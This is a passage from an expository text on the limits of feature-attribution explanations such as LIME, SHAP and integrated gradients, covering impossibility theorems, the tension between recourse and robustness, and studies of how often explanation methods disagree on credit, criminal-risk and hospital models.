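One example is useful for two of the three proofs. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) describes a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out enough from the background. Let x be the person's average brightness minus the background's, on a suitable scale. The picture's score is x², and the website accepts the picture if the score is at least 1, so a light person on a dark background does as well as the reverse.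 The example comes from van Erven's attempts to get a card for the Dutch railways, which rejected his picture for reasons he couldn't work out.

### Eight methods that fit a simple model near the input

LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that seven other attribution methods do the same, although their inventors arrived at them in quite different ways. All eight fit one template:

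$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here f is the model, x₀ is the input to explain, and G is the set of simple models g to choose from, in this case weighted sums. Z is the neighbourhood, a rule for generating random alterations ξ to the input. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on the altered inputs. The eight methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

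| Method | How it alters the input | What it tries to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | adds random noise, in the limit of no noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | adds random noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | adds random noise | outputs |
| Integrated gradients | multiplies all features by one random number from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × input | multiplies all features by one random number just below 1 | slopes |
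| LIME | switches random features off, favouring copies close to the original | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | switches random features off, with the weights that give Shapley values | outputs |
| Occlusion | switches off one feature at a time | changes in output |

Integrated gradients looks least like curve fitting, but the derivation is short. Multiplying every feature by the same number α, between 0 and 1, moves the input along the straight line from an all-zero baseline. A weighted sum has the same slopes everywhere, while the model's slopes vary along the line. The constant with the smallest average squared distance from a varying quantity is that quantity's average, so the best weight for feature i is

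$$w_i = x_{0,i} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x_0)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

which is the integrated gradients formula.

Some popular attribution methods don't fit the template. DeepLIFT, for example, can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, so it can't be approximating that function. None of the eight methods produces rules or counterfactuals.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

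A picture with x = 0.5 scores 0.25. The gradient there is 1, and the straight line with that slope through that point is x − 0.25. For pictures within 0.1 of this one, the line's error is never more than 0.01. At x = −1, however, the score is 1 and the line gives −1.25, an error of 2.25. The line with the smallest maximum error over all pictures from −1 to 1 is a flat line at 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5. But a flat line wrongly implies that brightness has no effect near x = 0.5.

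Han and colleagues generalise this. They define the distance between the model and the set of simple models as the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G} \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, 0, x).$$

For the picture score between −1 and 1, with absolute error as the loss, this distance, d(f, G), is 0.5. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem states that however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least d(f, G). The proof uses the input where the explanation's error is largest. No simple model has a worst-case error below d(f, G), so the explanation's error at that input is at least d(f, G). The new neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to that one.

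The proof needs no assumptions about the kind of model, but this generality also limits what it shows. The bad neighbourhood may be one nobody cares about. A user who wants to know the effect of brightening the person by 0.1 has no reason to mind an error at x = −1. The theorem also concerns only the largest error in the new neighbourhood, so the average error there could still be small. If the model is itself a weighted sum, like the loan score, then d(f, G) is 0 and the theorem rules nothing out.

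More importantly, the theorem applies to a fixed explanation, whereas a method can produce a new explanation for each neighbourhood. The template is such a method. Once the user has chosen the neighbourhood, the loss and the set of simple models, the best explanation is the one that minimises the loss. Han and colleagues say this too, and call the search for a best explanation futile only when nobody has specified a neighbourhood. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a single method for every purpose, as long as the user makes those three choices.

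#### Choosing among the eight

Han and colleagues also propose a test for choosing a method. If the model is a weighted sum, an explanation that is also a weighted sum should recover it exactly. Suppose a bank's score is 0.01 times income in thousands of pounds, and an applicant earns £45,000. Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weight, 0.01. The other five methods return 0.45, which is the weight multiplied by the income. Han and colleagues count this as a failure. For continuous features, they recommend either the three methods that pass or modified versions of integrated gradients and gradient × input.

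This recommendation makes sense for someone who wants to predict the effect of earning slightly more. But 0.45 is the correct answer to the question "How much did this income add, compared with no income at all?" The test favours the first question but doesn't show that the second is a bad one.

Their experiments also show that a benchmark that alters features in only one way largely determines which explanation methods do best. In 2022, they trained small neural networks to predict countries' life expectancy and whether borrowers would keep up payments on home-equity loans. For 100 cases at a time, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If a ranking is good, these changes should barely affect the output. When they replaced the features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead,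 gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

#### Later limits on simple explanations

Restricting an explanation to a small neighbourhood makes it more accurate, but the neighbourhood may have to be tiny. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) proves that when two classes lie on concentric spheres, any weighted sum used to explain a case either has a large error or covers a share of the data that shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. Halving the radius of a neighbourhood divides its volume by 4 with two features and by more than a million with twenty. An explanation that holds only in such a small region may not apply to any other real person.

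The alternative is to explain the whole model, which is harder still. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that, on average, explanations of a given complexity are at least as accurate when they only have to hold locally. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) considers explanations of any form, not only weighted sums, and proves that if an AI system performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both interpretable and completely faithful. Complete faithfulness is a strict standard, because the explanation has to describe all of the system's behaviour and distinguish it from every other system. The paper concludes that in many cases people should give up complete faithfulness, which most explainers already do.

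### Attributions that do no better than guessing

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that any attribution method that is complete and linear, as SHAP is, can fail even on questions about inputs fairly close to a person's own. Most people's questions concern such inputs, and the no free lunch theorem leaves open the possibility that SHAP answers them well.

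Completeness is the property that Lundberg and Lee called local accuracy: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs:

$$\phi(\alpha f + \beta g, x) = \alpha\,\phi(f, x) + \beta\,\phi(g, x).$$

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Neural networks are easily rich enough.

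#### Two banks with the same attribution

Suppose two banks score applicants only on how many credit cards they have. Bank A adds 0.1 for each card. Bank B adds 0.2 for each of the first three cards and subtracts 0.2 for each additional card. An applicant with four cards scores 0.4 at both banks, and an applicant with none scores 0 at both. If the baseline is no cards, completeness requires the attributions to add up to 0.4, so the only feature gets an attribution of 0.4 at both banks. Yet a fifth card would raise the score to 0.5 at Bank A and lower it to 0.2 at Bank B.

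Using the average customer as the baseline doesn't solve the problem. Bank B could change its scores for people with, say, ten or more cards until the two banks' averages matched, and the attributions would again be equal. Adding features doesn't solve it either. If a score is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, SHAP and integrated gradients compute each feature's attribution from its own term alone, so the same construction works for one feature at a time.

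Now suppose someone sees the attribution of 0.4 and has to say whether a fifth card would help. Whatever rule they use, it can only respond to what they see, so it answers "yes" with the same probability p at both banks. "Yes" is correct at Bank A and "no" is correct at Bank B. Let sensitivity be the rule's worst-case chance of saying "yes" when that is correct, and specificity its worst-case chance of saying "no" when that is correct. Then

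$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq p + (1 - p) = 1.$$

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1. The same reasoning applies to recourse, since the applicant wants to know which way to change the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues also apply their results to the search for spurious features, which a model relies on only because they happened to accompany the right answer in its training data.

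#### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem depends on both banks being possible. If the applicant knows that no lender's score falls as the number of cards rises, Bank B is ruled out and an attribution of 0.4 becomes useful. Similarly, SHAP becomes informative for shallow decision trees in the framework of Günther and colleagues.

It is also a worst-case result. It shows that a misleading pair of models exists, but not how often such models occur in practice. If nine out of ten models that give this attribution behave like Bank A, then someone who always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time. But the applicant would need to know that most of these models behave like Bank A, and can't learn that from the attribution.

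Even models whose output changes gradually can cause trouble. One extra card, for example, never changes Bank B's score by more than 0.2. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) similarly describes Lipschitz continuous models in which SHAP ranks irrelevant features above relevant ones. A model is Lipschitz continuous if its output can't change faster than some fixed rate.

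The theorem doesn't apply to methods without completeness, such as gradients. If we draw each bank's score as a line through its values, the slope at four cards is 0.1 for Bank A and −0.2 for Bank B, so gradients give the right direction for a small change. They can still be wrong about a larger one, because a score that falls at first may rise later. SHAP is both complete and linear, so the two properties are compatible, although *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that they conflict.

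*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) questions whether attribution methods should satisfy the usual axioms, such as completeness and linearity. It proves that methods satisfying these axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so a user who is unhappy with SHAP may gain little by switching to another of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites the impossibility result to argue that asking which of two disagreeing methods is correct is "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is reasonable when the dispute is about how to divide credit among features. But whether a fifth card would raise the score at Bank B has a right answer that doesn't depend on that preference.

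#### Tests on real networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested in experiments whether attributions predicted how trained models responded to changes. They reported the results as ROC curves, which plot the share of true cases a test detects against its share of false alarms. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and integrated gradients were often close to it, so the problem also occurs in models that weren't built to cause it.

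*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) reports more mixed results. It applies SHAP to concepts that a sparse autoencoder separated out inside a network, and compares SHAP's values with the measured effects of intervening on those concepts. On area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 at locating sentiment that the researchers had inserted into a text, but only 0.520 and 0.509 when they had deleted it. They suggest that a deletion shifts many concepts slightly, each by too little to detect.

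In the same test, SHAP values for individual inputs predicted the direction of a concept's effect better than SHAP values for the whole dataset did. They also seemed better at ranking concepts by importance, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for which concepts were active. A method can therefore be better at finding the direction of an effect without being better at finding its size, though users might expect the two to go together.

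#### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. This is easy for a single change. The applicant with four cards can have the bank enter five instead and see whether the score goes up.

If the question covers many possible changes, one can try a random sample of them. Suppose we want to estimate the share of changes that would succeed, to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees this if the number of queries n satisfies

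$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, 738 queries are enough to get within five percentage points, and 18,445 to get within one, however many features the model has. This is quick for a typical credit model but takes a lot of computation for a large language model. Customers usually have no access to their bank's model, so the bank would have to run the queries for them.

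Few methods do better than direct queries when the question is precise. Queries help less when an engineer suspects that something is wrong with a model but doesn't know what to test. The engineer might then use an attribution to choose which features to investigate, and check them with queries.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies the same principle to evaluating explanations. It starts from a specific decision task and measures how much an explanation could improve an ideal user's decisions, how much of that improvement people couldn't achieve without it, and how much people's decisions actually improve when they receive it. An explainer could score well on one task and badly on another, so there would be no reason to expect one explainer to be best for every task.

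### Advice that has to jump

Specifying the task doesn't always determine which explanation is best. Someone who wants a rejection reversed can reasonably expect an explanation to give a change that works and to be robust, so that two people with almost identical features get almost identical advice. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some models no single attribution method can do both.

They treat an attribution as a direction, in which a positive number means "increase this feature" and a negative number means "decrease it". In practice, people who receive SHAP or LIME explanations often get only the names of the top features, as Cheon and colleagues note, without a direction or an amount. Let T(x) be the set of changed inputs that are within the person's reach and give them what they want. An attribution method is "recourse sensitive" if, whenever T(x) isn't empty,

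$$\phi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \;\text{ for some } y \in T(x) \text{ and some } \alpha > 0.$$

This requirement is lenient. The attribution can have any length and point towards any change that works. If no change works, it can be anything.

The earlier website accepts a picture if x² is at least 1. If a user can change x by at most 1, someone at x = 0.3 has to go up by at least 0.7, because going down to −1 would take a change of 1.3. Someone at −0.3 has to go down for the same reason. The attribution must therefore be negative for every rejected picture below 0 and positive for every one above 0. If it changes without a jump, as robustness requires, it must equal 0 at x = 0. But an attribution of 0 gives no direction, even though a user at 0 can succeed by going either way. So no attribution method can be both robust and recourse sensitive for this website.

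Existing methods fail in different ways:

| | x = −0.3 | x = 0 | x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction that works | down | either | up |
| Gradient | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| SHAP or integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Change to the nearest counterfactual | −0.7 | −1 or 1 | 0.7 |

The gradient fails only at 0. SHAP and integrated gradients give the wrong direction for every rejected user below 0, because completeness requires the attribution of the only feature to equal x². The counterfactual always works, but its advice switches from decreasing x by 1 to increasing it by 1 as x rises past 0.

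Fokkema and colleagues saw similar failures when they ran the methods on actual pictures. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel 0, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive value. Changing all the pixels by the same amount does not change the contrast, so none of these explanations would have helped the user.

The general theorem covers any reach and almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. If the possible inputs span a distance greater than the user's reach, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both robust and recourse sensitive. The proof constructs a model with the same basic shape as the website's score, low in the middle and high on both sides.

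#### Does the jump matter?

One could argue that the jump is harmless. Users at −0.01 and 0.01 get opposite advice, but the advice is correct for both. Fokkema and colleagues themselves think recourse should take priority when the two demands conflict, and a rejected user would surely agree.

Measurement error makes the jump more serious. Suppose the website measures a picture at 0.01 when the true value is −0.01. It advises the user to go up by 0.99, which brings the true value to 0.98. The new score is about 0.96, so the website rejects the picture again, even though the user has made almost the largest change they could.

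Many models don't have this conflict. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays in the set, the nearest counterfactual is both recourse sensitive and robust. This holds for models that apply a threshold to a weighted sum of continuous features. It would also hold for a website that accepted pictures with x² of at most 1, because everyone outside that range would move towards it. The original website's accepted set isn't convex, since the line from −1 to 1 passes through rejected pictures.

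The conflict can also disappear when no advice would help the users near 0. If users can change x by only 0.9, those whose x starts between −0.1 and 0.1 cannot get their picture accepted, so the attribution can pass smoothly through 0 in that range.

The theorem also applies only when people use attributions as directions. *Mathematical foundations of explainable AI and advances in bandit optimisation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation that adopts the same interpretation, acknowledges that "importance" is often ambiguous and that the scores can be read in other ways. An engineer who uses the scores to see how much each feature contributed can have robust scores without worrying about recourse.

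#### Giving more than one direction

Fokkema and colleagues suggest letting an explanation contain a set of directions. At x = 0, the website could then report both "up" and "down" instead of choosing arbitrarily. This weakens the conflict but may not remove every jump. If the website lists only the changes within reach, the list goes from one option to two and back to one as x passes 0.

A list that ignores reach works better here. For any rejected picture, the website could report that x has to go up by 1 − x or down by 1 + x. Both amounts change smoothly with x. The user whose picture the website measured at 0.01 would see the options 0.99 up and 1.01 down, which are so close that a small measurement error could reverse their order. With many features there may be too many routes to list, so someone would still have to choose which to show.

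The explanation could also use more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected picture and involves no jump. But the user still has to decide whether to lighten or darken the background, which is the difficult part near x = 0.

### When the bank retrains its model

A bank that retrains its model can also change an explanation without any change in the applicant. Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can have all three of these properties:

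- It is faithful, so it matches how the model uses the features.
- It is stable, so retraining doesn't change it.
- It is complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of features and has nothing to do with attributions adding up.

One example is a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income. The two features carry much of the same information, so training can produce a model that relies mainly on either one, depending on the random numbers used. A faithful ranking puts income first for some of these models and second for others, but a stable ranking has to use the same order for all of them. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked.

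Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, so the problem is common in practice. They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting a tie between features that the average can't separate. In their tests, rankings then flipped less than 1% of the time.

The averaged ranking suits a researcher who wants to know which features generally help predict default. It is less useful to an applicant whom the bank refused using a single model. If that model relied mainly on income, a ranking that ties income with the debt ratio explains the refusal incorrectly.

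## How often explanation methods disagree

Since about 2021, researchers have been measuring how often explanation methods disagree on ordinary models and data, which proofs about the methods' limits don't show. The agreement between LIME and SHAP varies by dataset, from nearly the same ranking of features to unrelated rankings. The cause of a disagreement matters more than its frequency, because only some causes are reasons to use several methods.

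### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that raw numbers from different methods couldn't be compared directly. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One of them had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

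Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Suppose LIME and SHAP explain a loan refusal as follows, with positive numbers for features that pushed towards refusal:

| Feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcy | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Debt | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Savings | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Ignoring signs, LIME's top three features are bankruptcy, debt and savings, and SHAP's are bankruptcy, savings and age. The six measures then give these values:

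| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top three that both lists contain | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | share that both lists contain in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | share that both lists contain with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the two full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.4 |
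| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs of features that come in the same order | 2/3 |

The rank correlation comes from the differences d between each feature's two positions, which are 0, 2, 1 and 1. With n = 4 features,

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{4 \times 15} = 0.4.$$

The same two explanations therefore agree on two-thirds of the top features or on none of them, depending on the measure. An agreement figure means little without the measure used to calculate it.

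### Six attribution methods on the same predictions

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. One table lists seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and labels them as high or low risk according to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. For a neural network trained on this table, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that the two methods partly reversed each other's rankings of the features.

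Feature agreement looked better, but this is partly because the comparison used the top five features out of only seven. Two lists of five out of seven must share at least three features, and two random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

Gradients nearly always agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues' later derivation explains this pattern, since gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two measure contributions. A defendant's age can have a small slope and a large contribution, so the two pairs can rank it differently without either being wrong.

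Disagreement was worse on the German credit data, which has 20 features, and at least as bad for neural networks as for logistic regression. It was severe for news articles, where each word is a feature. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole regions of the picture, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

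Sampling error can't explain much of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, and for the COMPAS data they calculated the Shapley values exactly.

### Are the top-ranked features necessary or sufficient?

Disagreement between two rankings doesn't show which is better. Mothilal and Tan tested LIME's and SHAP's rankings against the model itself in 2021, using 200 random cases from each of three datasets: Adult-Income (8 features), LendingClub (8) and German-Credit (20). To test necessity, they let a counterfactual search change only one top-ranked feature and counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. To test sufficiency, they fixed that feature, let the search change everything else, and measured how far its success rate fell:

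$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{found by changing only the feature}}{\text{requested}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{found with all free} - \text{found with the feature fixed}}{\text{requested}}.$$

On German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. Changing all the features outside the top three together could almost always reverse the decision. Sufficiency was near zero on both German-Credit and Adult-Income because the search could almost always find a way to reverse the decision with a top feature fixed.

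LendingClub was the exception. Its data include a seven-level loan grade, which the lender assigns from credit scores and other facts to indicate how likely the borrower is to repay. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but sufficiency still stayed below 20% when DiCE was used to find counterfactuals.

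#### What the low figures mean

The necessity comparison is unfair to the top-ranked features because it compares one feature with all those outside the top three combined, which number 17 on German-Credit. Suppose a credit score adds up 20 features with slightly different weights, and an applicant is far enough above the threshold that losing any one feature wouldn't change the decision. Even if the ranking is correct, the top feature then has a necessity of zero, while the bottom 17 together can easily reverse the decision. Mothilal and Tan acknowledge that the number of features probably affects the result. A fairer test would compare a top-ranked feature with a single lower-ranked one.

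The results for single features are more favorable to LIME and SHAP. Necessity generally fell at each step from the first-ranked feature to the third, as it should if the ranking reflects necessity. The one exception on these datasets was LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult-Income, usually education.

The number of counterfactuals requested also affects a feature's measured necessity. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can produce at most one of eight requested counterfactuals, which limits its necessity to 12.5%. Changing a seven-level loan grade alone can produce at most six. This helps explain why the grade's necessity fell as Mothilal and Tan asked for more counterfactuals.

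The sufficiency test is stricter than the probability it is supposed to estimate. In the earlier loan example, a regular income has a sufficiency of 3/4, but a search that holds income fixed can still reverse the approval by removing both savings and the repaid loan. A test that requests only one counterfactual therefore measures a sufficiency of zero. The near-zero figures show that no single feature guaranteed the decision, which is unsurprising for a model with 8 or 20 features.

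These results do support the earlier warning against reading SHAP's scores as a list of what to change. On German-Credit, even changing the top three features together often wasn't enough.

#### Rankings built from counterfactuals

Mothilal and Tan also scored each feature's importance by counting how often it changed across a set of counterfactuals. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25, and it was sometimes negative when DiCE produced more counterfactuals. The two features that DiCE changed most, in 98% of cases, were the number of existing loans at the bank and the number of people the applicant had to support. LIME ranked them 13th and 18th.

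Part of this gap arises because DiCE selects for variety, which spreads its changes over more features. The method of Wachter and colleagues also searches for counterfactuals but doesn't select for variety, and its scores were closer to those of the attribution methods LIME and SHAP than to DiCE's.

LIME and SHAP agreed well on average for the two datasets with eight features, but their rankings for individual people often differed. On Adult-Income, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP ranked race and occupation higher. Someone who wants an explanation of their own case therefore can't rely on agreement averaged over 200 people.

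### Three accounts of one hospital model

The methods differed most on a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. It uses 222 features: 13 triage measurements of how ill the patient is, 9 demographic facts such as race and insurance status, and 200 yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints. DiCE ranked the triage features highest, LIME the complaints, and SHAP the demographic facts. LIME's and SHAP's scores were almost uncorrelated.

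An auditor's conclusion could therefore depend on the choice of method. Mothilal and Tan note that the model would look fair to an auditor using LIME, because the complaints seem to drive its predictions. SHAP and DiCE both ranked demographic facts above complaints, so an auditor using either would want to know why those facts mattered so much. Mothilal and Tan add that demographic facts can be legitimate medical signals, so a high ranking doesn't prove discrimination.

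Some of the difference may have little to do with the model. SHAP gave many complaints a score close to zero, and its ranking depended on how Mothilal and Tan handled ties. They gave tied features the worst position. If 150 complaints tied at zero, for example, each would rank 222nd, but giving them the best position would rank each 73rd. They also ran SHAP with its default settings, and Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that the default can drop features from the calculation and return exact zeros. The hospital figures show what an analyst with standard software might have seen in 2021, but not how far Shapley values and LIME would differ if calculated carefully.

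LIME more clearly misranked the severity score that a triage nurse gives each patient, if the purpose is to find what could change a prediction. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second, mainly because LIME ranked the severity score third for about a quarter of patients.

### The same method, run twice

The same method can also give different explanations for the same prediction. SHAP usually fills in absent features with values from a random sample of other people, so the explanation can change with the sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant called Alice, whom a model rates as a bad credit risk with a probability of 94%. In one run of SHAP, the top three reasons are her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run on the same model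 and applicant, they are her savings, current account and credit history.

Alice's case is extreme. For the median applicant in the same data, three features were in the top three in at least four of five runs. But instability was common on a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit. These figures are for a neural network designed for tables, with 100 people in each background sample:

| Dataset | Cases | Top feature differed in at least one of five runs | Top three differed between two runs |
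|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 68% | 49% |

The attributions barely moved, but their rankings changed because several features had scores so similar that a tiny change could swap them. Confident predictions weren't reliably more stable than uncertain ones, and on Give Me Some Credit they were sometimes less stable.

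Larger background samples reduce disagreement between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the sample from 100 people to 1,600 cut the share of pairs of runs with different top threes from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using everyone in the training set removed nearly all the disagreement. A popular shortcut is to replace the sample with a few typical, partly artificial people. This makes the results consistent across runs, but they can differ from results based on the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed in 89% of comparisons when using the shortcut, against 6% when using ordinary random samples.

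In November 2026, Patel found far less instability. Across repeated runs on 120 people from the Adult income data, the median rank correlation was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three features usually stayed the same. The model was a random forest, and the repeats seem to have redrawn the feature combinations but not the background sample. Hwang and colleagues drew a new background each time, which probably explains part of the difference. The two studies are compatible, and together they suggest that analysts should measure run-to-run variation in their own models, which takes only a few extra runs.

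### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Researchers have also kept the explanation method fixed and changed the model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets and looked only at cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the SHAP rankings of two models had a correlation below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. For defendants whom both models rated as high risk, a tree-based model ranked prior convictions first and logistic regression ranked age first.

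The size of the gap between trees and logistic regression is uncertain because Thackshanaramana used different versions of SHAP for the two. With LIME for both, on five of the datasets, the gap in average correlation was 0.08 instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana attributes the drop to LIME's linear approximation, but the different SHAP versions could also have contributed to the original gap.

A further experiment found perfect agreement between models of the same kind, which Thackshanaramana takes as proof that randomness in training explains none of the gap. However, the experiment compared a tree-based model with itself under different random seeds. With default settings, that software makes almost no random choices, so the two models were probably identical. Neural networks do vary, and in the same study, agreement fell below 0.5 in 34% of comparisons between two neural networks. Caraker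 and colleagues found that differences between 20 trained networks made the order of 87% of feature pairs unstable, compared with 11% for SHAP's sampling noise. But on their larger datasets, Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP's sampling caused more disagreement than retraining.

Requiring models to be more accurate doesn't seem to make their explanations agree more. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares networks that are nearly as accurate as the best one and predict the same class for an input. Their attributions still differ, and loosening the accuracy requirement barely changes how much they agree, especially for images.

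The explanations can differ and still be correct, because two models can approve the same person based on different factors, just as two loan officers can. The differences are a problem for a scientist who uses SHAP to learn which factors cause a disease, since SHAP might identify different factors for another equally accurate model.

### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 24 or 25 researchers and practitioners (their paper gives both figures). Each person saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network and said which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. People chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7% of those that involved it.

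Their reasons had little to do with the specific case. About a third concerned a method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Almost a quarter were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data. Another third were that one explanation fitted the person's intuition better. Choosing the more intuitive explanation is risky for anyone looking for faults in a model, because an explanation that reveals a strange or biased rule will often be less intuitive.

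The survey also asked how people dealt with disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered any, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. These 12 people are the 86% in the paper's summary. The other two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. Fourteen people are too few for a precise percentage, but they clearly had no shared procedure.

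### Which disagreements justify using several methods

*XALIGN* (2026) presents disagreement between explanations as a source of insight into a model, not a weakness. Whether that is right depends on why the explanations disagree.

Counterfactuals and Shapley values differ partly because they answer different questions. The same is true of gradients and gradient × input. Someone who has both questions needs both methods. More computation wouldn't make these methods agree, and forcing them to agree would lose information.

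Two methods that address the same question can still disagree because they make different technical choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements to choices such as how methods treat absent features, which reference point they use and how large a neighbourhood they consider. *GRANITE* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses one feature only in the term 2x₄. That feature's attribution is a straight line if absent features vary independently, but gains a curved part if they follow their correlations in the data.

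Even the format of the data can change an explanation. Patel grouped ages into three equally wide bands before passing them to an unchanged model. SHAP's attribution for age typically changed 59 times as much as it did between repeated runs, although the model's decision changed for only 5.8% of people. The top three features usually stayed the same, and in those cases someone who read only that ranking would have missed the change in attribution.

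Adding a second method is a poor way to deal with an arbitrary setting, because the second method has arbitrary settings too. The analyst should choose the setting that fits the question, report it, and check whether other reasonable choices change the answer. A tie-breaking rule rarely defines the question, but SHAP's baseline does and the width of LIME's neighbourhood can, so a user may want results from more than one baseline or width.

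Alice's two explanations come from the same method with the same settings, and they differ because of estimation error. She can use a larger sample or state that the top features are too close to rank. Adding LIME would give her a third list without showing which of the two SHAP lists is closer to the exact Shapley values.

An analyst can separate these causes of disagreement. Running the same method several times shows how much of it is noise, and changing one setting at a time shows how much depends on technical choices. If two methods still disagree, the analyst can ask whether each answers a question that someone has.

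None of these studies divides the disagreement among the three causes, so nobody knows how much of it supports using several methods. Mothilal and Tan treat the differences they found as a reason to combine methods and warn against looking for a single best one. Their argument is good for DiCE and SHAP, which measure different things. It is much weaker for the near-zero correlation between LIME and SHAP in the hospital data, where an analyst should first rerun SHAP with more samples, turn off its automatic feature selection and try another rule for ties.

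## Explanations for people who want a decision changed

If LIME and SHAP give a refused loan applicant different lists of reasons, the better list depends partly on what the applicant wants to do with it. The applicant may want to understand the refusal, correct a mistake in the bank's records, contest discrimination or qualify next time. These aims require different information, and an explanation that serves one can hide information needed for another.

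### Four aims and the explanation each one needs

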